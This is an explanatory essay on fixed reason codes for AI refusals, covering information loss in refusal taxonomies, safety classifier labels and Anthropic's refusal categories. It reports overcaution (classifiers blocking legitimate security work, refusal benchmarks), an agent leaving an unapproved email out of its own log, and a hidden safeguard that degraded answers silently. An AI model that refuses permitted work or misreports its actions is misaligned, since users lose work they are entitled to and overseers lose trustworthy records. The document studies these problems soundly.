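# Fixed Reason Categories and the Accuracy of AI Explanations for Refusals and Actions

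## What a reason code is and how it reaches the reader

When an AI system declines a request, takes down a post or turns away a loan applicant, the system or the company running it usually gives a reason. Often the reason comes from a list written in advance, such as a set of policy labels, stock apologies or numbered lines on a credit notice. The list lets software sort refusals and lets people count them, but it also limits which reasons anyone can report. If the actual cause of a refusal is not on the list, or if several causes combined to produce it, the reported reason will be vague, incomplete or false.

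### One declined request

Suppose a network administrator at a hospital uses a support assistant that a software company built on Claude Fable 5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. She asks for a script to check whether the hospital's servers still have a known security flaw. A safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or outputs and can block them, flags her request before Claude can answer. Anthropic's servers then send the software company's program a code, "cyber", and a line of explanation instead of an answer. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's page for developers, gives a sample response in which that line reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."

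The program acts on the code. It may pass the same request to another Claude model, in which case the administrator gets her script and may never learn of the refusal. Or it may show her a message, which Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to write themselves. She might then read "Sorry, something went wrong", which a programmer could have written months before she made her request.

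A classifier made a decision, a service turned the decision into a code, a program passed something on, and a person read it. Four terms help distinguish these steps. The *ground* is what led the system to refuse or act, and there may be several grounds at once. Here the ground was presumably that her wording resembled a request for attack tools. Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger this classifier. The *stated reason* is what the system, or the service around it, gives as the ground. A *reason code* is a stated reason chosen from a predefined list, and the *taxonomy* is the full list with its definitions.

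Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a small taxonomy of codes for why a response ended. The reasons include finishing naturally, hitting a length limit, calling a tool, and declining. For each code, it describes the circumstance covered and what the developer's software should do. Many taxonomies have a *residual category*, usually called "other", for whatever the remaining codes do not cover. Some allow *free text*, an explanation in the reporter's own words.

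### Who decides and who explains

An administrator who reads "This request was declined" cannot tell whether the model refused, a classifier blocked the request, or the software company had banned the subject. This omission is easy to make because the explanation often comes from a different component than the decision.

Anthropic's programming interface alone has three routes by which a refusal can reach the reader. A classifier's refusal arrives as a code, a request that fails an input check returns an error, and a refusal by the model itself comes as ordinary text. The last route is the only one on which the same model both refuses and words the refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models phrase refusals, gives some idea of the proportions. In 77% of its cases, the models returned a message that did not comply with the request. In another 2%, an error showed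 that a safety filter had blocked the request. The study describes such an error as in some ways a "maximally bare refusal" and excludes these cases because they contain no wording to analyse. A model later asked about one of those blocks would have to guess at the reason.

Some decisions also come from the operator, the business that puts a model into a product and gives it rules as instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a shop whose assistant may not give refunds because store staff have to approve them. The shop also tells the assistant to use sympathetic language when it turns customers down, and doesn't want them to know about that instruction. If a customer asks about refunds, the assistant should explain the refund rule without revealing the instruction to sound sympathetic. This explanation is accurate,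 but only because the shop gave the model its rule and allowed the model to repeat it.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) finds that language models' explanations of denied requests can still fail when the rules behind the denials are fully open to inspection. The study focuses on recourse, meaning whether an explanation helps the person get a different result, so a model can name the right rule and still lead someone to fix the wrong thing.

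Things are less clear-cut where one model does both jobs. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how "I don't know" and "I won't" differ inside models. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt concerns something fictional or otherwise unsupported, which no model could know about, and another concerns a real and sensitive target. Each of these has a near-identical harmless version that the model should answer. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the model's internal activity on the harmless version from its activity on the refused prompt, then averaged over the sets to get a direction that represents refusing on that ground.

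In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the two directions were largely similar. Their cosine similarity (1 means identical, 0 unrelated) peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and half of the way through the network. Signals specific to one ground for refusal or the other emerged mainly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues describe this as a process that first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

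The measurements come from the last position of the prompt, so the model already has some information about the ground for refusing before it writes anything. The result therefore doesn't show that the model refuses first and finds a reason afterwards. It also doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it words its explanation, and the models tested are small by the standards of late 2026.

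### Vague, false and withheld reasons

In the hospital example, suppose the classifier's log shows exactly which line of the administrator's request triggered it. If she reads "this falls under our security policy", she has a *coarse report*, which is true but omits detail the service had recorded about the reason. If she reads "this assistant only handles billing questions", she has a *false report*, because the request was blocked for a different reason. The false report leads her to look for another assistant, where the same request may well fail again.

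Whether a report is coarse depends on what was known. Some classifiers may produce only a label. If "cyber" is all the information available, careful wording later can't recover which line triggered the label.

A service can also withhold its reason and be open about doing so. This makes no claim about the reason, so it is neither a coarse report nor a false one. OpenAI illustrates the difference between withholding and lying with an example in which a system instruction forbids the model to use the word "delve" and a user asks whether the instructions contain that word. OpenAI accepts "Sorry, I can't help with that" but counts "No" as a violation, commenting that the assistant should refuse rather than lie. Saying nothing can also mislead. If a developer has required metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles, the assistant should mention that it can't answer in miles,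 rather than just give a figure in kilometres.

Anthropic's position is close to this. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its models. It allows Claude to keep its reasons for declining to itself if that seems prudent, but Claude should be open about not helping, "taking the stance of a transparent conscientious objector". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi quotes this passage with approval.

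There are decent reasons for withholding. OpenAI points out that detailed policies against revealing dangerous information can themselves contain that information. It also allows an exception to its own rule. The model may lie, as a last resort, when even refusing some adversarial prompts would reveal the secret. Both documents state intentions, and OpenAI says its deployed models do not yet fully meet them.

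A bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" is honest but incomplete, because the user cannot tell whether someone is withholding a reason or the service had no way to include one. If a reason is being withheld, adding "I can't tell you why" would make that clear.

### Conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits

Complaints about a stated reason can concern different things. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, which is about the records organisations keep of their decisions, distinguishes four properties that are easy to confuse. *Conformance* means that the required fields are present, filled in and consistent with one another. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough for a reader to understand the decision, see its limits, work through it again or challenge it. *Fidelity* means that the record is true about the decision, so that the rule it cites is the rule the decider applied.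 *Merits* concern whether the decision was right.

The administrator's "cyber" conforms because it is a listed code in the correct field. It is adequate for a program that has to pick another model, but hardly for her. It has fidelity if the cyber policy is what triggered the classifier. The decision itself was probably wrong, since she was checking her own hospital's servers. She might well call the reason false when she actually objects to the decision.

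A computer can check whether a record conforms to a format, but Brandes shows that a record can pass and still be uninformative. A *schema* is a machine-readable description of which fields a record must have. The schema for Brandes's own format accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer a reader's questions were empty. Stricter automatic checks rejected that record but passed the five example records that come with the format, although these had evidently been written from a template. The examples for a dispute over a label and a decision to admit a piece of software had the same instructions for lodging a challenge, which a reader notices at once. Brandes found similarly uninformative text in real statements from online platforms.

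Even a careful reader can't judge a record's fidelity from the record alone. Brandes wrote up an imaginary decision on whether an item in a dataset should be labeled "medical device". The annotators had split two to one, and a model's suggested label sided with the minority. Brandes then falsified the record, changing the dissent to agreement and making the decision unanimous. The falsified record passes every automatic check and reads well. To catch it, someone would have to compare it with the annotation platform's log. Brandes invented all of these records, so they can't show how common such falsehoods are, but one example is enough to show that a false record can pass every check of form.

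*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this using a firm's claim that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. The proof compares two possible versions of the same month. In one, every email was approved. In the other, one email was not approved, and the agent left it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any procedure that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both versions. Either "true" or "false" would be wrong for one of them, so the only safe answer is "undecidable".

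Signing the log does not help, because a signature protects only the entries that exist. A second log would help if it came from the mail gateway and the agent played no part in producing it. Zhao cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident chain over an agent program's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28. Brandes applies this reasoning to decision records, where a check that reads only the record cannot distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form. In the hospital case, the outside record could be the classifier's own log, provided the program writing the user's message cannot alter it.

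An explanation can also be faithful when the decision it explains is wrong. In another of Brandes's invented cases, a rule treats a change to a clinical trial's main outcome as material only if the change came after enrolment began. The system applies the rule to a change made before enrolment and gets the wrong result. The record is still useful because it gives the true dates, so a reader can apply the rule again and find the mistake.

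Brandes also makes timing part of fidelity, counting only the reasons the decider relied on when deciding. The idea comes from administrative law. American courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and in 2020 the Supreme Court restated that an agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not supply new ones. A chatbot asked to explain an earlier refusal is in a similar position to an agency in court. Its account may be correct, but on Brandes's argument a reader cannot tell a late explanation from a rationalisation.

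### Who reads the code

The affected user wants to know what to change or where to object. The developer's program uses the code to choose what to do next. Anthropic tells developers to display the explanatory sentence but not to parse it in software, because its wording may change. The code determines which model the service recommends for a retry and, for some codes, whether the refusal costs money. The auditor, who may be a regulator, a researcher or a company employee, counts codes to find out, for instance, how often a service blocks legitimate security work.

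These needs conflict because a user needs detail about her own case, a program needs a short, fixed list of codes, and an auditor needs codes that everyone applies the same way.

Counting can also affect what people enter. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about keeping records for accountability. Most of those who had seen this record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was for the better, but some described colleagues who sorted events into flattering categories or falsified the records.

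## How a fixed list loses or falsifies a reason

A fixed list can produce false reports even when everyone who uses it is careful. Some other false reports come from people who fill in forms carelessly or to their own advantage.

### Two measures of loss

When a service reports a refusal, a program, a model or a person converts the reason for it into a code. If every reason has its own code and everyone files correctly, a reader can work back from the code to the reason. If two reasons share a code, she can't tell which one applied. If the code's definition doesn't cover the reason at all, she will also believe something untrue.

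The simplest measure is the share of reports that are false, meaning that the definition of the code they give excludes the actual reason. A report with a broad but correct code doesn't count as false, even if it tells the reader little.

The other measure is the information lost, written H(G|R), which information theorists call conditional entropy. It gives the reader's average remaining uncertainty about the ground once she has seen the code. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a single code r, the uncertainty is

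H(G|r) = −Σ p(g|r) × log₂ p(g|r)

where p(g|r) is the share of reports under r whose ground was g, and the sum runs over all the grounds. Averaging this over the codes, with each code weighted by how often it appears, gives H(G|R). A result of zero means that the code always settles the ground.

H(G|R) measures how much uncertainty about the ground remains for a reader who knows how the service assigns labels, which most users don't. Suppose a service swapped two labels, reporting every cyber refusal as "bio" and every biological one as "cyber". Anyone who knew about the swap could recover each ground, so no information would be lost, yet all of those reports would be false. Judging a list therefore requires measuring both lost information and false reports.

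### Five lists for the same hundred refusals

Suppose a service refuses 100 requests, each for one reason. It refuses 40 because they could enable cyber harm, 20 because they could enable biological harm, 20 because of doubt about the user's purpose, 10 because the request left out necessary information, and 10 because an operator's instruction ruled the subject out. How accurately a fixed list records these reasons depends on the list and on how people use it.

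| List | What ends up under each code | False reports | Bits lost per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "declined" only | declined: all 100 | 0 | 2.12 |
| (b) "cyber" and "bio" | cyber: 40 cyber, 20 doubt, 10 missing information; bio: 20 biological, 10 operator | 40 | 1.24 |
| (c) "cyber", "bio" and "other" | cyber: 40 cyber; bio: 20 biological; other: 20 doubt, 10 missing information, 10 operator | 0 | 0.60 |
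| (d) List (c), with accurate free text for "other" | as in (c), with the ground written out | 0 | 0 |
| (e) List (c), with half the cyber cases filed as "other" | cyber: 20 cyber; bio: 20 biological; other: 20 cyber, 20 doubt, 10 missing information, 10 operator | 20 | 1.15 |

With the single code "declined", the reader learns nothing about the ground for a refusal, so the loss is the full uncertainty in the mix of grounds. The cyber cases contribute 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.529 bits, biological harm and doubt contribute 0.464 each, and the two smallest grounds contribute 0.332 each, for a total of 2.12 bits. Someone trying to find out the ground would need to ask at least 2.2 yes-or-no questions per refusal on average, even with a well-planned order of questions.

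With only "cyber" and "bio", 70 reports carry "cyber", and their grounds divide 40, 20 and 10, leaving 1.379 bits of uncertainty. The 30 "bio" reports divide 20 and 10, leaving 0.918 bits. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1.379 + 0.3 × 0.918 = 1.24 bits, so the two-code list leaves much less uncertainty than "declined". But 40 of its reports are false, and a user who takes "cyber" literally will be wrong 30 times out of 70. An auditor who has the filing rules might reasonably prefer this list, but the user would be better off with "declined" alone.

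Adding "other" removes the conflict. Every "cyber" and "bio" report is now true and exact, so the only uncertainty is in the 40 "other" reports. Their grounds divide 20, 10 and 10, which leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty in each. These reports are 40% of the total, so the average loss across all reports is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60 bits. The loss falls to zero if someone writes the ground accurately beside each "other", which takes 40 short explanations.

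The last row uses the same codes, but half of the cyber cases are misfiled under "other". The 60 reports in that group now divide 20, 20, 10 and 10, so the loss is 1.918 bits within the group and 0.6 × 1.918 = 1.15 bits overall. The 20 misfiled reports count as false because "other" means "none of the listed codes". If the service defined it as "unspecified", those reports would be coarse rather than false, and the loss would still be 1.15 bits.

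### Missing and merged categories

All 40 false reports under the two-code list come from *forced choice*, which means having to pick one listed option even when none fits. Nobody filed them carelessly, but the list had no code for doubt, missing information or an operator's rule.

A missing category can also cause a harmful prompt to be labelled safe. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, built small classifiers that sort harmful prompts under seven codes and output "safe" when none applies. They left election disinformation out of their first version because that part of the public standard they started from was still unstable. A prompt that is harmful only as election disinformation therefore comes out as "safe" unless the classifier assigns it one of the other codes by mistake.

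Human labellers face the same problem. For *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, for bias, sexual content and violence. The labellers could also add comments. One image, made from a prompt about red paint on a sleeping man, appeared to show blood. Labellers chose "violent" 28 times and "other" twice. In the comments, they wrote that people would take the paint for blood unless someone explained it. The list had no code for an image that viewers could misread.

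Labellers mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times in 5,372 comments. Nearly half of those mentions were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images labelled "not harmful". The comments are better evidence of which harms the list lacked than of how common those harms were, because labellers commented on only 16.8% of their ratings and a third of labellers never commented.

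Merging categories is a milder fault and often a deliberate one. Cruz Filho and colleagues grouped the 12 hazards in the standard they used into seven codes, partly because some hazards had too few training examples for a separate code. They combined violence with weapons, and hate speech with defamation. If a prompt is defamatory, a report of "hate or defamation" is true but less specific than it could be.

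A reason can become false when its code is later converted into other categories. To compare their results with the standard, the researchers in one paper expand each code back into the hazards it came from, a step they call "lossy but consistent". A defamatory prompt would then also count as hate speech. Their code for sensitive information also includes leaks of confidential company material, which no public standard covers. That code expands into privacy and intellectual property, and neither quite describes a leaked business plan.

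In the worked example, suppose the service merged "cyber" and "bio" into one code, "dangerous knowledge", and kept "other". The 60 merged reports would split 40 and 20, which adds 0.6 × 0.918 = 0.55 bits to the 0.60 already lost. The total loss is 1.15 bits, the same as from the lazy filing in list (e), but the merger makes no report false.

### Overlapping codes and single slots

Sometimes two codes fit the same case and the reporter has no way to know which to use. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image recognition, has several such pairs of labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) identifies a handful of classes that are essentially duplicates, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) questions the distinction between "monitor" and "screen".

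Reason codes for refusals can overlap, as can the categories that online platforms use to report moderation decisions in the EU. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 language models decline biology research requests, and sorted the replies under 16 reason codes. One code covers replies that cite a safety policy, another biosecurity risk, and a third potential misuse or weaponisation. If a model declines because its policy forbids help with a toxin that someone could turn into a weapon, all three codes fit.

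Neither measure detects this fault. Suppose the service in the worked example had both "cyber" and "hacking" on its list, and staff split the 40 cyber refusals at random between the two labels. Every report would be true, and a reader could still identify the reason for each refusal, so the service would score no worse. But an auditor who counted "cyber" would find about 20 cases instead of 40. And if one office always wrote "cyber" while another always wrote "hacking", their statistics would differ even though they refused the same requests.

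The opposite problem arises when a case has several reasons but the form has room for only one. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "computer mouse" but also shows objects from at least 11 other classes. Anthropic's refusal record likewise has a single category field, so a request that touched two policy areas would still get only one code.

Suppose that doubt about the user's purpose contributed to half of the 40 cyber refusals. Even if the list had an accurate code for every ground, a service that could report only one code per refusal might report all 40 as "cyber". None of those reports would be false, but a reader couldn't tell the 20 refusals with one ground from the 20 with two, which loses 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 bits of information. A user who rewrote her request to remove the cyber risk might then be refused again because of doubt about her purpose.

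Allowing only one category per item sometimes rests on an untested assumption that one is enough. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, used the classifier Llama Guard to propose labels, which human annotators then reviewed. Llama Guard gave 99% of the items just one hazard, so the annotators were told to choose only the most fitting category. But the classifier's labels are weak evidence that second hazards are rare. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) sorted 547 GitHub issues about failures of AI coding assistants and allowed several labels per incident because many incidents involved more than one kind of failure. Software can also assign several labels. The classifiers that Cruz Filho and colleagues built score each code separately and list every code above its threshold, highest score first.

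### Convenient defaults and outdated lists

People use a convenient default, a code that is always available and roughly fits, even when a better one exists. Death certificates are a good place to measure this habit. Epidemiologists need one underlying cause for each death, and they call an entry a "garbage code" if it is too vague or could not have been the underlying cause.

Forthun, Ellingsen and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records*, found that the official cause was a garbage code for 22.6% of the 248,225 deaths they analysed in Norway from 2018 to 2023. In 24.4% of those cases, the certificate also contained a more informative code, though not necessarily the true underlying cause. The remaining certificates had no better code, and the doctor may not have known the cause.

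Garbage codes were 21% less likely on electronic certificates than on paper ones, after adjustment for age, sex and place of death. The electronic form prompts doctors for a more specific diagnosis when they enter only an ill-defined one. Unspecified pneumonia made up 12.5% of garbage codes on paper certificates and 3.5% on electronic ones. If doctors can be more specific when prompted, some of the earlier vagueness was probably habit, although the registry also introduced courses and written guidance with the new form.

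A rule can also assign a default reason. Weidener and colleagues had three judge models choose the reason code for most replies, but when a provider's filter had blocked a reply, they skipped the judges and recorded "safety_policy". They define that code as explicitly citing safety policies or guidelines, which a blocked reply doesn't do. Their list included "other", which would have been accurate.

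Of the 2,223 refusals the researchers counted from Anthropic's models, 2,218 are labeled "safety_policy". They take this near-uniformity as a sign that a filter was producing a few stock refusals. Some of the uniformity may come from their own rule for labeling refusals. On a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should decline, every refusal from Anthropic's models came back as a filter block.

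When many reports are filed under a default such as "other", it's hard to tell from outside whether the filing was lazy or the list had too few codes. In the worked example, "other" holds 40 reports if the filing is honest and 60 if it is lazy, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which kind of filing produced it. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* found that American health insurers put 77% of the claim denials they reported for 2021 under "all other reasons", but that figure alone doesn't show whether the cause was lazy filing or too few codes.

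Lists also fall behind practice. Web servers answer each request with a numbered status code, and for years a site that blocked a page on legal grounds had to use 403, "Forbidden", which doesn't show that the reason is legal. Bray (2016), in *RFC 7725 HTTP-status-451*, added code 451 for that purpose. *Why 451?* (2015), a post by a member of the group that maintains the web's protocol, explains that he and others resisted at first because only the numbers from 400 to 499 are available for errors of this type, and they could run out. Every addition to a fixed list has some drawback of this kind, even if it's only that more programs need updating.

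Anthropic's codes have changed quickly. In 2025, when one of its classifiers stopped a response, the developer's program received the word "refusal" without a reason, which is in practice list (a). The current list has codes such as "cyber" and a residual category, "general_harms", so it is closer to list (c).

Improving the list makes old and new figures hard to compare. When the service in the worked example adds "other" to "cyber" and "bio", its count of cyber refusals falls from 70 to 40 and its count of bio refusals from 30 to 20, although it has refused the same requests. Forthun and colleagues warn of the same problem in mortality statistics, where a drop in the use of garbage codes can look like a change in how many people die of a particular disease.

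### What the measures leave out

The worked example has five grounds for refusal, and every refusal belongs to exactly one. Nobody has such a list for a language model. Son and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal and found that they separate mainly in a model's upper layers, so the number of grounds may depend on which layers one examines.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives good evidence that refusal has more than one internal form. Its experiments altered models' internal activity along 11 directions associated with refusal, and a judge model sorted the resulting refusals into five kinds of framing, such as an appeal to the model's inability to act. The most common framing varied with the direction. The experiments don't show how many grounds for refusal there are, because the researchers chose both the directions and the framings, and because a framing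 describes how the stated reason is worded.

The number of bits lost depends on how finely the analyst divides the grounds. Suppose an analyst splits the 40 cyber refusals into 20 about malware and 20 about network scanning. Under list (c), the loss rises from 0.60 to 1.00 bits, although no report has changed. Comparing two services by this measure makes sense only if the analyst divides the grounds the same way for both.

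Neither measure accounts for how much harm an error does. Under the two-code list, 10 people whose requests broke an operator's rule were told they had asked for something biologically dangerous. For a nurse using her employer's assistant, that could be a serious accusation. Another 10 people, who had left out a detail, were given the reason "cyber", which is annoying and wastes some of their time. Each group adds 10 to the number of false reports.

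The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates causes of death, sorts garbage codes into four classes by how far they could mislead health policy. "Sudden death" is in the worst class because the true cause could be an infection, a chronic disease or an injury. "Pneumonia, unspecified" is in the least serious class because the true cause probably lies within a single disease category.

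A service could do something similar by weighting each kind of misfiling. If a baseless report of biological danger counted five times as much as any other false report, the two-code list would score 80 instead of 40. The service would have to choose the weights, though. *A composite metric for assessing data on mortality and causes of death* treats vague codes that carry some information as 50% more informative than codes that carry none, and calls that figure arbitrary.

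## Category codes from safety classifiers and model services

In the hospital example, the code "cyber" probably came from a numerical score. A safety classifier typically gives a request a score for each kind of harm it covers, and a program compares the scores with thresholds and picks a label. The label can misdescribe the request before anyone writes an explanation.

### From scores to a label

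Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 for cyber harm, biological harm and general harm, and gives the administrator's request 0.72, 0.01 and 0.78. The company blocks cyber requests above 0.60 but general ones only above 0.90. Her request exceeds only the cyber threshold, so it is labeled "cyber" even though it scored higher for general harm. If the company used a threshold of 0.70 for every category, the same scores would exceed it in both cyber and general harm. A service that allows several labels could report both. A service with a single field would have to choose one, and if it chose the category with the highest score, it would report "general harm".

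It can be sensible to set different thresholds for different categories. A company might block biology requests on weak suspicion because missing a dangerous one could do far more damage than refusing a harmless one. The code then depends partly on how much risk the company accepts in each area, which the code doesn't show.

How the classifier computes its scores also matters. If each category has its own score, as in Cruz Filho and colleagues' classifiers, a request for malware to sabotage a biology laboratory could get 0.9 for both cyber and biological harm. Other classifiers divide a total of 1 among all the categories, including "safe", so two equally strong categories can get at most 0.5 each. A program that checks each category separately against a threshold of 0.6 would then let the request through, even if "safe" had scored almost nothing.

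Some classifiers are language models that write their labels as text. Meta's Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" and follows "unsafe" with the codes of the categories it identifies as violated. A developer can decide whether to block by setting a threshold on the probability of the word "unsafe", but that threshold doesn't apply to the category codes. The model can assign a high probability to "unsafe" even when it assigns a low probability to the codes it writes next.

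In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that take a written policy and the content to judge, and return a verdict with a written rationale. A developer who finds a category missing can add a paragraph to the policy instead of collecting examples and training a new classifier. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reading a policy for every request is slower. The rationale can give a user much more information than a category code, but a model generated it, and it may not describe what determined the verdict.

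### Catching a harm and naming it

A classifier can block most harmful requests but often misidentify the type of harm. Suppose it checks 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. It flags 90 of the harmful requests, 63 of them with the right category, and it also flags 30 harmless ones. It correctly classifies 90 harmful and 870 harmless requests, so its accuracy on safe versus unsafe is 96%. But only 63 of its 120 category codes, just over half, name a harm that was present.

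The codes on the 30 harmless requests are hard to score. "Cyber" may accurately report which threshold was crossed even though the request was innocent. An evaluation of whether codes describe requests should count those 30 as errors, but testing whether codes report what triggered the block requires the classifier's scores, because the text of the request doesn't show which threshold was crossed.

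Companies also use different categories. Meta's Llama Guard 3, from 2024, has 14 hazard categories, including defamation, elections, privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice such as medical or legal help. OpenAI's moderation service, which had 13 categories after a 2024 update, has none of those five, but it has a separate harassment category, which Llama Guard 3 lacks. A message bullying a named colleague would fit "harassment" in OpenAI's list, but in Meta's it might count as hate or defamation, or fit no category. If researchers translate both sets of codes into a shared list before comparing them, some of the disagreement they measure will come from the translation.

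Anthropic's category names vary slightly across its own pages. A help page for people whose conversation switched models lists four types of classifier: cybersecurity, biology, frontier LLM development and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The list for developers has no "distillation" but does have "reasoning_extraction", which seems to be the nearest match. A developer whose prompt told Claude to write out its reasoning may not have intended to copy the model, so "reasoning_extraction" would describe her request accurately but "distillation" might not.

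### Five categories and a null

When a classifier declines a request that a developer sends through the Claude API, the response has a `stop_reason` field, which gives the general reason it ended, set to "refusal". A separate record, `stop_details`, holds the policy category and a one-sentence explanation. As of November 2026, Anthropic documents five categories and one empty value.

| Category | What it covers | Warning that harmless work can trigger it | Charge if refused before any output |
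|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development | yes | no |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | yes | yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | yes | yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer | no | yes |
| general_harms | Any other area of the usage policy | yes | no |
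| null | A refusal that maps to no named category | no | no |

The warnings about harmless work are useful because they help developers avoid treating the code as a finding about the user. A message such as "you asked for help with a cyberattack" would go well beyond what the code "cyber" supports. Even the sample explanation, that the request "could enable cyber harm", describes a possible result and not the user's intent.

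This list has two ways to record that nothing fits. "General_harms" means that the request fell under the usage policy but outside the four named areas. A request about nerve agents would probably belong there, because the list has a code for biology but none for chemistry. Null gives no information about the area. Anthropic calls it a normal, permanent value, so developers have no reason to expect a later version to replace it with a code. Allowing null is better than forcing a choice, but a developer who receives it can't tell whether the service lacked a suitable category or had not identified one.

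The explanation field may add little information, although it looks like free text. It is null whenever the category is null, so it is missing where a few words would help most. The reference for Anthropic's Ruby client library describes the field as null "when no explanation is available for the category". That wording suggests that each category has a stock sentence, and the one published sample restates its category. If every "cyber" refusal carries the same sentence, that sentence helps a person who doesn't know the code but doesn't reduce the uncertainty measured by H(G|R).

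A category code doesn't show where the flagged text was. The classifiers for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and content from connected services, so Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a switch to another model. Suppose the administrator attached a security bulletin that quotes malware. The category "cyber" might be correct, but she would reword her question, which was fine, and leave the attachment alone. A field giving the location of the flagged text would help her more than a finer category, though it would also help someone trying to get past the classifier.

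Developers can run into the same difficulty with "reasoning_extraction". The instruction that triggers it is often in a system prompt, a tool description or a data format with a field called "reasoning", all of which the developer wrote. A user who was told that she had tried to extract the model's reasoning would be baffled. Anthropic's unusually concrete guidance for this category is to check those places and ask for a short explanation or a summary instead. This points developers to a fix, which the category alone doesn't do.

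Anthropic also mentions bringing "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards to block fewer legitimate requests. If those signals affect individual decisions, two people could send the same text and get different results. The person who was refused would see the category "cyber", but the taxonomy would have no category for the other part of the reason, which is how much the service trusted her account.

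### Codes that also set prices and choose models

Applications can also use the category to decide what to do after a refusal. Anthropic first documented the field in May 2026, in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), as a way for an application to "route different classes of refusal to the right next step". Since July, a developer can have the service resend a declined request to whichever model Anthropic recommends for the category. Some categories have no recommended model, including "reasoning_extraction", for which the refusal stands and the developer has to change the prompt.

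For routing, two reasons need separate codes only if they call for different actions. If nerve agents and bomb-making both lead to the same fallback model, the software doesn't need to distinguish them, even if the difference matters to an auditor or to the person who was refused. A company might also split a category because half of it can safely go to a weaker model. Readers would then see a distinction that reflects the weaker model's abilities more than the request.

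Charges also depend on the category. Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output if its category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction", to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these three because it measures few false positives in them. Anthropic's sample refusal, for a short request of 412 input tokens (fragments of words), would cost about 0.4 cents at Claude Fable 5's price of $10 per million. The same kind of refusal would cost $2 for a coding agent that resends 200,000 tokens of history, ignoring any discount for repeated text.

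Anthropic doesn't charge for "cyber" and "general_harms" refusals, which suggests that it isn't yet confident enough about false positives in those categories to do so. That fits the warning that ordinary security work can trigger "cyber". But "low volumes" of false positives don't imply a low rate. If a category produced 20 refusals a day and 10 of them were mistakes, the volume of mistakes would be low, but the code would be wrong half the time.

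Charging by category also gives both the service and the customer a financial interest in the label. A borderline request that fits both "bio" and "general_harms" costs money under one code and nothing under the other. I don't think this implies bad faith, but it is a good reason to record how the service chooses when two categories apply.

When a second model answers, the response includes a marker with the names of both models and the category that caused the switch. For about an hour afterward, the service may send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model, and those turns have no marker because no model declined them. The usage record still shows which model answered, but only the earlier turn includes the reason for the switch. A program that saves each turn separately would need to copy that reason to the later turns.

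### How the list changed during 2026

As late as spring 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* still described only the code "refusal", with no category. The missing category mattered less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic designed that model's filters to stop extended work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. A developer who knows that a service filters only one subject can infer the subject from the code alone. The single code became inadequate as the number of grounds for refusal grew.

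On May 28, Anthropic published the categories "cyber" and "bio", with null for everything else. It added "reasoning_extraction" on June 9 with the release of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's release notes tied this category to terms of service that restrict reverse engineering and copying of the model's outputs, whereas the November definition describes only what the user requests. The newer definition is easier for a developer to act on, but it omits the rule behind the refusal.

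The "frontier_llm" code began with a hidden safeguard in Fable 5. The safeguard detected requests aimed at developing frontier language models and made the answers less effective without notifying users, so they received no code at all. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. The company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it. Anthropic would now openly send flagged requests to an older model and return a reason for those made through the API.

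A list of software releases in PulseAugur's *Anthropic updates Claude Code with enhanced background sessions and bug fixes* shows that Anthropic's Python library added the "frontier_llm" category on June 9, where it was listed as a bug fix. This was the day before the announcement.

It isn't obvious which reason the code "frontier_llm" stands for. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026), discussed the restriction as a way to slow AI self-improvement. The documentation ties the category to competing models and Anthropic's commercial terms. Both purposes could be real, and the code doesn't distinguish between them, though a researcher who receives it might accept one and object strongly to the other.

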